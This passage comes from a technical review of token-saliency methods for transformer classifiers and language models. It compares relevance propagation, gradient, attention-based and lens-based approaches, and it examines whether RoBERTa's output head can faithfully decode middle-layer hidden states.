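The same thing happened in small attention networks without a softmax. You et al. built two that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this direct comparison, so the size of the problem in BERT is unknown.

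They also used BERT sentiment classifiers to compare several methods with leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and records the change in the class score. On SST, the collection of movie reviews behind SST-2, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the simpler CP-LRP. On the longer reviews in IMDb, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 on the two datasets, even though they satisfy completeness and don't depend on the order of multiplication.

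Leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either. In "bleak and desperate", masking one adjective may change little because the other is still there. Masking also produces inputs unlike those in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge. But these problems do not easily explain a correlation of zero, which weakens the case for preferring integrated gradients because of their mathematical properties.

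*LIG* (2026) is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It applies integrated gradients separately to each attention block and each feed-forward block, so completeness holds at every step and the steps can be chained as in relevance propagation.

### Following words upward with ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), follows each word's contribution in the other direction, upward through the layers. It is designed for models such as GPT-2, which predict the next word from the text on the left. The score for a predicted word is the dot product of the final hidden state at the last position and that word's vector in the unembedding. Because each block adds its output to the old hidden state, the final hidden state is the sum of the layer-0 vector and the block outputs. If the rescaling in the normalization step is held constant,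 the score is also a sum with one term per block.

The method then divides each attention term among the positions that attention drew on, treating the attention weights as constants. Above the first layer these positions are already mixtures. To deal with this, the method builds a matrix for each layer, showing how much each position contributed to each other position, and multiplies the matrices together down to the input. Leaving out learned offsets, the result is

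$$\sum_w R_w + \sum_l F_l = \text{score of the predicted word},$$

where $R_w$ is the credit of input word $w$ and $F_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $l$ at the last position. The method doesn't assign $F_l$ to any word, so some of the prediction remains unexplained, just as decoding loses the part of a position score that goes to words outside the review.

ALTI-Logit applies the unembedding only to parts of the final hidden state, which is the state the unembedding was trained to decode. It links positions to input words by tracking the vectors that attention moved. Someone who prefers ALTI-Logit could object that the same vectors are available to Decoded Grad-CAM, which relies on a guess about vocabulary instead.

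The method requires two forward passes, and the second has to be written specially for the architecture. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama but not to BERT. BERT normalizes after each block instead of before it, so the method would need a substantial redesign. The same problem would make it hard to use on Hou and Castañón's RoBERTa classifiers.

### A comparison on subject-verb agreement

These methods are hard to compare on movie reviews because nobody knows which words a classifier used. Arras and colleagues chose a task where the answer is easier to guess. In "The reviews of the film are glowing", a language model should predict "are" rather than "is" because "reviews" is plural, even though "film" is closer to the verb. A good saliency method should therefore give "reviews" a high score.

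They took real sentences from an existing collection, used a parser to find the subject of each verb, and removed invalid and trivial cases, leaving about 29,000. For sentences in which the model preferred the right form of the verb, the methods had to explain the difference between its scores for the right and wrong forms. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. "Gradient size" means the magnitude of the gradient at each token, without multiplying by the input.

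| Method | BERT (smaller) | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP, attention constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was best on Llama and tied for first on BERT, while ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2. The larger versions of the three models showed much the same pattern, except that AttnLRP led outright on BERT, with 0.641 against 0.555 for gradient size. Arras and colleagues don't know why the ranking changes between model families whose architectures are so similar. Because it does change, it is risky to assume that a result from one model holds for another.

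Even the best methods gave a lot of credit to words other than the subject. On the smaller BERT, only 26 per cent of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, and no method exceeded 41 per cent on any model. Arras and colleagues also checked whether only the subject token had a positive score, and all three decomposition methods did worse than random. They blame the check's assumption that no other word supports the right verb. That explanation is reasonable, because other words may well support it. Still, the result provides no evidence that the signs of the scores are useful.

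Results on this test are sensitive to which word is labeled as the correct subject. In an earlier version of the test, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. It reported an average reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for the subject, using ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the correct subjects.

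The corrected key still assumes that the model used the subject, though the model might have used "several", "these" or an earlier verb instead. The test also included no method that decodes through a vocabulary, and its models predicted words rather than classifying texts. The test is good evidence that tracing credit through every layer can work, but it doesn't show whether AttnLRP would beat Decoded Grad-CAM on a movie review.

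### Keeping each position with its word

Probably the best argument for leaving a position's score with the input word at that position is that Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original token from a BERT hidden state. Leaving the score there also keeps separate scores for repeated words and loses no credit to words outside the review.

The remaining problem is to decide which positions mattered. Attention weights show where the model collected information, but not whether that information affected the class score. *Grad-SAM*, by Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, combines them with their gradients. The score of position $j$ is

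$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\sum_{i} a^{lm}_{ij}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a^{lm}_{ij}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ the number of attention heads per layer, $N$ the number of positions, and $a^{lm}_{ij}$ the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. A word gets a high score if other positions attend to it and if attending to it more would raise the class score. (This follows the paper's explanation. Its matrix formula, read in the usual way, puts the attention a token receives in a column, while the text adds up a row, so anyone implementing it should check the direction.)

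The ReLU matters a lot. BERT has 144 attention heads, and Barkan and colleagues found many attention weights that were close to zero but had negative gradients. Without the ReLU, these could together cancel the few large positive terms. On AG News, they kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, masked the rest, and measured how well BERT still classified the stories. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.921 for Grad-SAM, 0.778 for Grad-SAM without the ReLU, 0.855 for attention alone, and 0.942 for the full text. When they masked the top 20 per cent instead, a simpler method based on attention from the start marker did better than Grad-SAM on AG News, causing a bigger drop in accuracy.

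Grad-SAM does not separate the information from different words that is mixed in a hidden state. If the position of "bad" receives attention at layer 10, Grad-SAM credits the word "bad", whatever else the hidden state at that position contains by then. The method also ignores the value vectors, so its scores don't reflect how much information the attended position had to pass on. It excludes the special markers from the ranking. Its advantage is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

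AttCAT, by Qiang, Pan and colleagues, puts the content of the hidden states back in. If $s_i^{(l)}$ is the position score at layer $l$ and $\bar a_i^{(l)}$ is the attention weight for that position, averaged over heads, the word at position $i$ receives

$$S_i = \sum_l \bar a_i^{(l)}\, s_i^{(l)} .$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all layers, so AttCAT needs about as much compute as Grad-SAM. It sums over the layers, so the score also includes the lower ones, where a position has mixed less with its neighbours. But Brunner and colleagues estimate that the mixing is already considerable there, and AttCAT still gives a position's own token all the credit. Its defenders could reply that the decoding weights don't measure contributions either.

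CA-LIG, from *Explainable AI*, makes more of an attempt to undo the mixing. At every layer it computes position scores $R^{(l)}$ with integrated gradients, normalizes them, and multiplies them by the gradients $G^{lm}$ of the attention weights. It averages over the heads and adds an identity matrix for the skip connection:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m G^{lm}\odot \mathrm{Norm}\big(R^{(l)}\big), \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(L)} .$$

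Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method normalizes the rows of each matrix before multiplying the layers together, and $C$ is meant to show how much each input word influenced each final position. The experiments use this version of the formula; the full version has a setting that can mix in the position scores alone. The printed order of the product looks wrong, because the later layers should be on the left if rows stand for the positions that receive information, as they do in the paper's definition of attention.

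*Explainable AI* bases its claim that CA-LIG is faithful on the completeness of integrated gradients. But normalizing the scores and multiplying the matrices doesn't preserve the total, and a table in the same paper describes conservation as only approximate. The paper also criticizes Hou and Castañón for identifying informative layers without following how relevance develops through the whole network. In its one case study, on the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing", relevance peaked at layers 8 and 12, which gives some reason to look at more than one layer. With 12 layers and 50 steps, CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes, and the paper recommends it mainly for offline analysis. The experiments covered only encoder models such as BERT.

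Huang and Chan designed Grad-ELLM for models that generate text one token at a time. For each new token, it takes the gradient of that token's score with respect to the attention output $o$ at the last position. The score of position $i$ in one layer is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_k}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ik}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the new token's score, $v_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of the value vector and $\lambda_i$ is a weight based on attention. The method adds up the scores from several layers. With the real attention weights, the terms $\lambda_i v_i$ add up to $o$, so before the ReLU the formula divides a linear estimate of that layer's effect among the positions. This takes the value vectors into account, which Grad-SAM doesn't.

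By default, however, Grad-ELLM doesn't use the real attention weights. It replaces them with similarities between queries and keys, rescaled between 0 and 1, because the softmax makes the map too sparse. A position that the model almost ignored can then receive substantial credit for resembling one it used. This may produce a fuller map, but it is a strange choice for a method meant to be faithful. In Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion tests on Llama, the version with the real weights did better on average.

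Grad-ELLM also assigns each value vector to the word at its position, even in layers where that vector mixes information from several words. It took 0.32 seconds per movie review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, making it the fastest gradient method Huang and Chan timed. But a user has to choose how many layers to add up. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and picked the best setting for each dataset and model using the same π-Soft metrics they later used to compare methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such a setting.

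### Does tracing through every layer add noise?

Hou and Castañón have a fairly easy answer to the methods that keep positions, which is that the score of a mixed hidden state doesn't belong to one word. They answer the methods that go back to layer 0 by arguing that a signal passing through every layer becomes noisy and highlights structural words, such as the "and" in "unflinchingly bleak and desperate".

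There is good evidence that plain gradients are unreliable for token saliency. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input placed the subject among the top two tokens slightly less often than random scores did, and Arras and colleagues describe its maps on Llama as very noisy. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, but this doesn't necessarily help, judging by the near-zero correlations that You and colleagues found for the method.

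AttnLRP is evidence against the argument that tracing credit back through every layer makes the maps noisy. It passes through the same layers as gradient times input, but on Llama it found the subject in 88 per cent of sentences, compared with 37 per cent for gradient times input, and its maps were sparse and focused. The noise therefore seems to come from using plain gradients, and stopping at a middle layer is only one way to reduce it.

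The complaint about structural words is harder to assess. Subject-verb agreement depends on sentence structure, so a method that filtered out structural information would do badly on it. The movie review doesn't resolve the question either, because the classifier may really have used "and".

Stopping at layer 7 also leaves five layers of gradients. When You et al. removed AttnLRP's softmax rule from one layer of BERT at a time, agreement with leave-one-out on SST improved most around layers 6 and 10. That rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so Decoded Grad-CAM may have a similar weakness in the upper layers, and skipping the lower layers can't avoid it. This is only indirect evidence, because Decoded Grad-CAM doesn't otherwise use AttnLRP's rules.

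The two approaches can be combined, because Arras and colleagues' implementation can compute relevance at any hidden layer and Hou and Castañón's equation 6 accepts any position score. An experiment could compare AttnLRP run down to layer 0 with AttnLRP stopped at layer 7 and decoded, using the same classifier and reviews. If the decoded scores were more faithful, stopping early would have a benefit that doesn't depend on the noise in plain gradients.

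## Can the output head read a middle layer?

Decoded Grad-CAM applies RoBERTa's output head to hidden states from around layer 7, although the head received only layer 12's output during pre-training. Hou and Castanon conjecture that this works, and call the head a universal decoder. If they are wrong, the position scores may still be good, but the method will assign them to the wrong words.

At layer 7, the head might give high probabilities to words unrelated to the review, or it might return a sensible word that isn't where the information came from. Most of the published evidence concerns whether the decoded words are sensible. Because the method uses the decoding weights to divide credit, they also have to reflect where the information came from.

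### Gaps in the argument

A shared set of 768 features doesn't guarantee a shared code, but skip connections, also called residual connections, give some reason to expect one. Each layer adds something to the old hidden state instead of replacing it. If that were all a layer did, the final state at any position would be

$$h^{(12)} = h^{(7)} + \sum_{l=8}^{12} u^{(l)},$$

where $u^{(l)}$ is what layer $l$ adds. Decoding layer 7 would then mean decoding the final state with five additions missing. That should work if the additions are small, or if they mostly sharpen what is already there.

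RoBERTa is more complicated than this sum. It normalizes the vector after self-attention and again after the feed-forward network, each time multiplying every feature by a learned factor. Ten of these steps lie between layer 7 and the head's usual input. Normalization also helps a little, because it gives layer 7's output roughly the size the head usually receives. The feed-forward network is a bigger problem for the view that a layer just mixes its inputs. It can respond to a combination of features by adding a new one, such as a feature for an insult that a negation has turned into praise. The new feature may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

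Brunner and colleagues measured how much a single layer of BERT changes its input. For each hidden state, they looked for the most similar state one layer down, without training anything. The match was usually at the same position, so a single layer doesn't change much, and it changes a vector's direction less than its length.

Small changes can add up, though. If each layer turned a vector by 10 degrees in the same plane, five layers would turn it by 50 degrees. The cosine similarity between the original and final vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, would fall to 0.64. Real hidden states may drift more or less than this, so the drift has to be measured.

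The assumption that fine-tuning barely changes the weights looks safer. Brunner and colleagues repeated the lookup on two BERT models fine-tuned for classification. These differed most clearly from the original model at the last layer, mostly in the length of the vectors. A hidden state at layer 7 depends only on the weights of layers 1 to 7, so changes to the upper layers can't affect how the head decodes it.

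### Matching BERT's hidden states to their words

The same study comes close to testing the conjecture because it measured, at each layer, how often a hidden state could be matched to its own word. Brunner and colleagues used 408 short texts (21,723 tokens) and counted successes on texts held out from training.

Compared directly with the layer-0 vectors, without any training, hidden states stayed close to their own words up to about layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. Decoded Grad-CAM favours layers 5 to 9, all of which fall within this decline. So by the middle of the model, a hidden state no longer looks much like the word it started from, at least in the original coordinates.

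A linear map trained for each layer (a single matrix) recovered 93 per cent of tokens even at the last layer, and more at lower layers. The hidden state therefore still contains the token's identity, but reading it requires a change of coordinates.

In BERT, a map trained to decode tokens from one layer seems to transfer to lower layers but not to higher ones. This favours Hou and Castanon, because Decoded Grad-CAM relies on downward transfer. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer tokens as the layers went up, and fewer than 70 per cent at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94 per cent of tokens at its own layer and improved almost steadily on the layers below. A map trained on layer 6 worked well on lower layers and badly on higher ones.

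This is the best evidence for the conjecture among the studies covered here, but the output head differs from these maps in several ways:

- The maps learned to recover the word that was in the input. The head mostly learned to fill in words that a mask had hidden, which is a different skill.
- The maps only had to choose among the tokens of one text, between 26 and 92 of them. The head divides its probability among about 50,000. The decoding weights keep only the input's own words, so the *ranking* of those words faces a similarly easy test, but the amount of probability they receive does not.
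- A layer-0 vector includes an embedding for the position in the sequence, so a map could identify a token partly by where it stood. The head can't do this. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much of their result, because other work found that BERT discards most positional information after layer 3.

If the head behaves like the map trained on layer 12, each position's own word should usually rank first among the words of the review at layers 5 to 9. That would show that the head's output at these layers isn't nonsense, but not that the other decoding weights, which move credit from one position to another word, are meaningful.

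Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover the words one, two or three places to the left or right of a hidden state. The maps recovered these neighbours to some extent, but much less well than the state's own word, and recovery got worse with distance and with depth. The output head was never trained to find neighbours, and even a linear map trained to do so has trouble finding those of "bad" in its hidden state.

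### Word identity fades and returns

BERT's training objective may cause word identity to fade in the middle layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three models with the same six-layer architecture, one to translate English into German, one to predict the next word, and one as a masked language model like BERT. The models had the same starting weights and training text, so differences between them had to come from the objective.

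One study estimated how much a hidden state reveals about its own input word. It collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and word, meaning how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the word. Mutual information fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and fell less in the translation model. In the masked language model, it fell at first, then recovered at the top two layers.

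Voita and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of mutual information are unreliable in large spaces, so they checked the result another way. They took 1,000 occurrences of a word, added 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it (for "is", these include "are", "was" and "were"), and counted how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves had nearly the same shape as the mutual information curves.

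They explain this as a two-stage process in masked language models. The lower layers gather context and lose some information about the exact word, producing a more general state. The upper layers then rebuild a specific word, which the output head requires. The pattern held across the data sizes, language pairs and starting weights they tried.

This is a potential problem for the universal decoder. If the stages scale with depth, the top two of six layers correspond to layers 9 to 12 in RoBERTa. Nearly all of Hou and Castanon's best layers (6, 8 and 9 on AG News) would then come before the model has rebuilt its words. The scaling is a guess, since the two stages may not scale evenly in a 12-layer model.

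The two studies seem to conflict, because Brunner and colleagues could recover words at every layer. Their different methods probably explain the discrepancy. A trained map can pick out a few directions that preserve the word and ignore the rest of the hidden state, while clusters and nearest neighbours depend on the whole vector. In middle layers, the word may be encoded in a small part of a hidden state that mostly represents other information. Voita and colleagues also made the task harder by adding confusable words, whereas an ordinary sentence seldom contains many near-synonyms.

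This suggests that the decoding weights at layers 5 to 9 may be wrong where the head confuses words with similar meanings. At the position of "bleak", the head may spread its probability over "bleak", "grim", "dreary" and similar words. Only "bleak" is in the review, so it still gets the credit, but the method discards the probability assigned to the other words. A review that contains several near-synonyms, such as "dull, tedious and boring", is more vulnerable, because the head may confuse words that are all in the input and move credit between them.

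The output head may decode middle layers least accurately for rare words. In the masked language model of Voita and colleagues, rebuilding a specific word took larger changes for rare tokens than for frequent ones. A rare word's middle-layer state would then be further from anything the head can decode. In movie reviews, many of the words that express an opinion are rarer than "and" or "is", so the method could most understate the saliency of the words that readers care about most.

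Hou and Castanon's results give some indirect evidence that the output head doesn't fail completely on middle layers. When they masked or revealed words in order of their decoded scores, layers 5 to 8 did better than a random order on SST-2, which would be hard to explain if the head returned nonsense there. But a head that returned each position's own word, leaving every score where it was, might have done as well. Hou and Castanon don't report how often the head returns the right word at any layer.

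### Lenses for generative models

Researchers who study models that generate text have been decoding middle layers for years. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final output head to an earlier hidden state. In these models the head is usually just a normalization followed by the unembedding $U$, so for a hidden state $h$ at layer $l$ the readout is

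$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

Because the model predicts the next word, the logit lens returns guesses about that word instead of the word at the current position. It is still the method most similar to the one Hou and Castanon use with RoBERTa.

Decoding through the output head works better in some layers than in others. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a browser tool around the logit lens, report in *PatchLens* that early layers often give superficial or apparently unrelated words, while later layers converge on the final answer. They also warn that information the model needs later may not appear among the top-ranked words.

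Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the logit lens in 2023 with the tuned lens. It replaces $h$ with $A_l h + b_l$, where the matrix $A_l$ and the offset $b_l$ are trained for each layer so that the readout approximates the model's final prediction. The correction makes sense only if layers use different coordinates. The linear maps of Brunner and colleagues are much the same idea with a different target. For RoBERTa, a tuned lens would mean training one map per layer in front of the output head, so it would no longer be true that Decoded Grad-CAM needs no extra training.

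The Jacobian lens obtains the correction from the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change in a hidden state would change the final layer, on average. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the hidden state after layer $l$ at position $t$. They compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

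averaging over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$, and over the position itself and every later one, $t' \ge t$. This gives one matrix per layer, and the readout is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h)\big).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that the remaining layers pass every direction through unchanged, which is roughly what the universal-decoder conjecture assumes about RoBERTa. $J_l$ describes how the output depends on the middle layer's hidden state. How each input word contributed to that hidden state is described by a different Jacobian, from the input to the middle layer, which the Jacobian lens doesn't contain.

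Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens gives meaningful words in earlier layers where the logit lens gives uninterpretable ones, but its readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. Above that range, the readout mostly shows the model's upcoming output.

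In a 12-layer model, this range would run from about layer 5 to layer 11, which includes all of Hou and Castanon's best layers. This overlap is only weak evidence that the output head can read those layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates text and is far larger than RoBERTa, and the range applies to a lens that corrects for changes of coordinates, while Decoded Grad-CAM uses the head without any correction.

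Middle-layer states often decode to words that are not in the input. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to "count to five and introspect deeply", the lens decoded some of its middle-layer states as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. A masked language model is more likely to keep each position tied to its own word. But if some of RoBERTa's middle-layer states also decode to words outside the review, the decoding weights can't represent them, because the method discards those words.

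### What an average Jacobian leaves out

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one particular input. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average of many Jacobians needn't resemble any of them. If a feature raises some output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the output in every context. In four open language models, they found that the average Jacobian stretched vectors in a visibly different pattern from the Jacobians of individual prompts.

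They work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The factor $\rho_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the effects at different later positions agree. The factor $\rho_c$ does the same for different contexts. The lens therefore gives more weight to information whose effect is large and consistent across later positions and contexts.

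To test this, they trained two-layer transformers to track several hidden variables whose properties they could set. The lens ranked the variables in nearly the order the theory predicted, though the results were noisier in the experiments that varied agreement between contexts. They tested the predictions only on toy models like these.

Ostrow and colleagues also reject a more optimistic interpretation of the lens. Yan and colleagues had argued earlier in 2026 that the average Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the output from the hidden state, in the least-squares sense. If so, it would be close to a trained correction but need no training. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument requires hidden states to follow a Gaussian distribution, whereas in transformers a few features take values far larger than the rest. The two corrections could still be similar in practice,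 but the argument doesn't prove that they are.

A Jacobian lens for RoBERTa would be easy to build. One would average the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 12 over many texts, apply it to the hidden state, and pass the result to the output head. It would make sense to use only each position's effect on itself, because the head predicts each word from the state at that word's position. Averaging over other positions would also suppress information that changes from one word to the next, which the decoding weights need. Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with a version that left out future positions, so this restriction probably does no harm.

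The correction would still handle negation poorly. Whether "bad" counts for or against a film depends on the words around it, and averaging over contexts weakens information whose effect depends on context. A better lens might decode "bad" more reliably and still miss how "not" changed its meaning.

### A sensible word can be the wrong source

Even if the head returns a sensible word at every position, with or without a correction, the decoding weights could still be wrong, and the measurements on BERT suggest they often would be.

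In BERT's last layer, another token contributed more than the position's own at about 30 per cent of positions. Brunner and colleagues' linear map still identified the right token at 93 per cent of positions in that layer, so at least 23 per cent of positions decoded as their own token even though another had contributed more. At every layer, the share of positions where another token contributed most was at least as large as the share the map got wrong.

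The conjecture requires the output head both to recognize words and to measure how much each word contributed to a hidden state, and these two jobs conflict. For the decoding weights to match the measured contributions at layer 6, the head would typically have to give a position's own word only about a seventh of the probability it assigns to words in the review, and divide the rest among the other words according to their influence. A head that is good at recognizing words would instead put most of its probability on one word, and the more it did so, the worse its probabilities would describe a mixture.

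The softmax makes this worse because, although it is useful for choosing a word, its probabilities are a poor measure of a mixture. Suppose a hidden state is a 60-to-40 blend of "bad" and "not", and the unembedding gives the two words proportional scores of 12 and 8. Considering only these two words, the softmax gives "bad" a probability of 98 per cent and "not" 2 per cent. It turns any difference of 4 between scores into a ratio of about 55 to 1, whatever the proportions of the blend.

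The head can also make the opposite error, giving weight to a word that contributed nothing. Voita and colleagues randomly replaced some of the words in their masked language model's input. At the replaced positions, hidden states in higher layers contained less information about the replacement and more about the original word, which the model had to predict from context. A state can thus resemble a word that was never in the input. In an ordinary review, the expected word and the actual word are usually the same, so it is hard to tell which one a state reflects.

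To separate the word's own effect from that of its context, one could replace "desperate" with the mask symbol and decode layer 7 again as a control. Any probability that the head still gives to "desperate" must come from context. Subtracting that probability from the original decoding weight would roughly estimate how much of the weight depends on the word's presence.

Lincroft and colleagues decoded a generative model's hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. They then copied this state into the same layer of another run, where the model had to name the city of the Colosseum, and it answered "Paris" instead of "Rome". The decoded words were sensible, and copying the state showed that the model could use the information in it. But neither step revealed how much of that information came from "Eiffel"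 and how much from "Tower", which a saliency map has to show.

Barez and colleagues make a related point about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a hidden state. A probe may find information that the model never uses. It can also succeed when the information is absent, by learning accidental patterns, so they recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. The output head avoids this second problem because it wasn't trained on the middle layer. The first problem remains, but Decoded Grad-CAM partly addresses it by using gradients to decide which positions matter.

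However, the gradients don't identify which part of a hidden state matters. A position score depends on all 768 features, while the decoding weights reflect only what the head can express as words. Ostrow and colleagues report that, in the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, the part of a hidden state that a few vocabulary words could describe never accounted for more than 10 per cent of its variance. Variance doesn't measure importance, and RoBERTa may differ from those models. But if the classifier relies mainly on the part that the head can't express, the method will divide that part's score using weights from another part.

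### Comparing decoding weights with measured contributions

The contribution estimates of Brunner and colleagues make a more direct test possible. Let $x_j$ be the layer-0 vector at position $j$ and $h_i$ the hidden state at position $i$ of the chosen layer. The contribution of word $w$ to that state is

$$C_{wi} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,\mathrm{token}_j = w} \lVert \partial h_i / \partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_i / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

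The sum in the numerator combines repeated words, because the decoding weights have only one row for each distinct word. Each column of $C$ adds up to one. The columns of the decoding matrix $D$ usually don't, since some of the head's probability goes to words outside the review, so they need rescaling:

$$\tilde D_{wi} = \frac{D_{wi}}{\sum_v D_{vi}} .$$

The amount lost before rescaling is worth reporting separately because it shows how much credit the method discards at each position. Start and end markers can be left out of both matrices, as long as the columns of $C$ are rescaled too.

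A simple measure of disagreement at position $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w \big|\tilde D_{wi} - C_{wi}\big| ,$$

which is 0 if the two columns are identical and 1 if they have no word in common.

The number means little without a baseline. The natural one is undecoded layer saliency, which in matrix form has a 1 in the row of the position's own word and 0 everywhere else. Decoding is only worthwhile if it comes closer to the measured contributions than this baseline does.

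In the earlier "not bad" example, the invented decoding weights at the "bad" position were 0.20 for "not" and 0.60 for "bad", or 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling. If the measured contributions were 0.45 and 0.55, the disagreement would be 0.20 for decoding and 0.45 for the undecoded baseline, so decoding would help. If the head had been more confident, with weights of 0.02 and 0.90, the disagreement for decoding would be 0.43, almost the same as the baseline's.

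One should also compare the two matrices with the own-word entries removed. Both methods will usually link "bad" to its own position, and this agreement could hide that the remaining weights are arbitrary. A rank correlation over the other words would show whether the head gives more weight to those that contributed more. Shuffling the columns of $D$ between positions gives a baseline for chance.

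The SST-2 validation set, with 872 sentences, would be a reasonable place to start, using all 12 layers of the kind of classifier Hou and Castanon used. Computing exact derivatives for a 25-token sentence takes 25 × 768 = 19,200 backward passes per layer, one for each feature at each position. If the size of a derivative matrix means the square root of its summed squared entries, it can be estimated with fewer backward passes. The method takes the dot product of the hidden state at a position with a random vector of independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then computes the gradient of the result at the input. On average, the squared length of that gradient at each word equals the squared size of the matrix for that word, so a few dozen random vectors per position should give a decent estimate.

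Measured contributions are also imperfect, because a derivative only describes the effect of small changes. A word can matter greatly to a hidden state that no longer responds to slight changes in it. Masking each word in turn and recording how far every hidden state moves would provide a second reference. If the two references agreed with each other but not with the decoding weights, it would be hard to defend the weights as a measure of influence.

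The comparison also treats all 768 features alike, although the classifier doesn't. For example, "not" may have contributed 45 per cent of the state at "bad", but only to features that have no effect on the class score. A stricter test would compare the credit each word receives from a position, $D_{wi}\,s_i$, with the word's effect on the class score through that position.

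## How the choice of layer changes faithfulness

The choice of layer in Decoded Grad-CAM determines how much of the network lies between the position scores and the class score, and which hidden states the output head decodes. The first and last layers are a good place to start, because much of what happens there follows from the formulas alone.

### The two ends of the network

At layer 0, each position holds a single token, so the position score is ordinary gradient times input and needs no decoding. Hou and Castanon use this score as a baseline and call it vanilla Grad-CAM. Computing it requires backpropagating from the class score through all twelve layers.

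At layer 12, the classifier reads only the state at the start marker. Call that position 1. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so $s_i = 0$ for every other position, and equation 6 has only one term left:

$$S_w = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D_{w1}\, s_1\big) = D_{w1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1) .$$

The factor $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1)$ is the same for every word. If it is zero, the map is blank. Otherwise the words rank by $D_{w1}$, the probability that the output head gives each of them at the marker. The class enters the formula only through $s_1$, so it can't affect the ranking. In the earlier "not bad" example, the head gave "bad" a probability of 0.30 at the marker and "not" a probability of 0.10. If those were the probabilities at layer 12, "bad" would score three times as high as "not" in any map that wasn't blank, whether the label was "positive" or "negative".

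This argument comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. It suggests that the last layer is a bad choice, because the ranking then depends entirely on what the head decodes at the marker's position, which is probably the worst position to decode. If the head was trained at that position at all in pre-training, it was to recover the marker itself, not to predict words of the text. Fine-tuning also trains the marker's final state to encode the classification.

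The result depends on the classification head, though. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained classifiers that read the average of BERT's hidden states instead of the marker. With this kind of head, every position has the same gradient at the last layer, so the position scores differ only because the hidden states do. Layer 12 would then be usable, so the best layer may differ between classifiers built on the same model.

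One layer down, at layer 11, the other positions can have scores again, but they can reach the class score only through the marker's attention in the final layer. In one attention head, the marker collects $z_1 = \sum_j a_{1j} v_j$. Position $j$ can change this sum through its value vector $v_j$, which has the weight $a_{1j}$ in front of it. It can also change how well its key matches the marker's query. Call that match, before the softmax, $e_j$. Its effect is

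$$\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial e_j} = a_{1j}\,(v_j - z_1) .$$

Both routes contain the factor $a_{1j}$, so a position that the marker hardly attends to usually scores near zero at layer 11, even if its word mattered a lot in lower layers. Starting at layer 7 leaves five rounds of attention in which information can reach the marker through other positions.

### What changes in between

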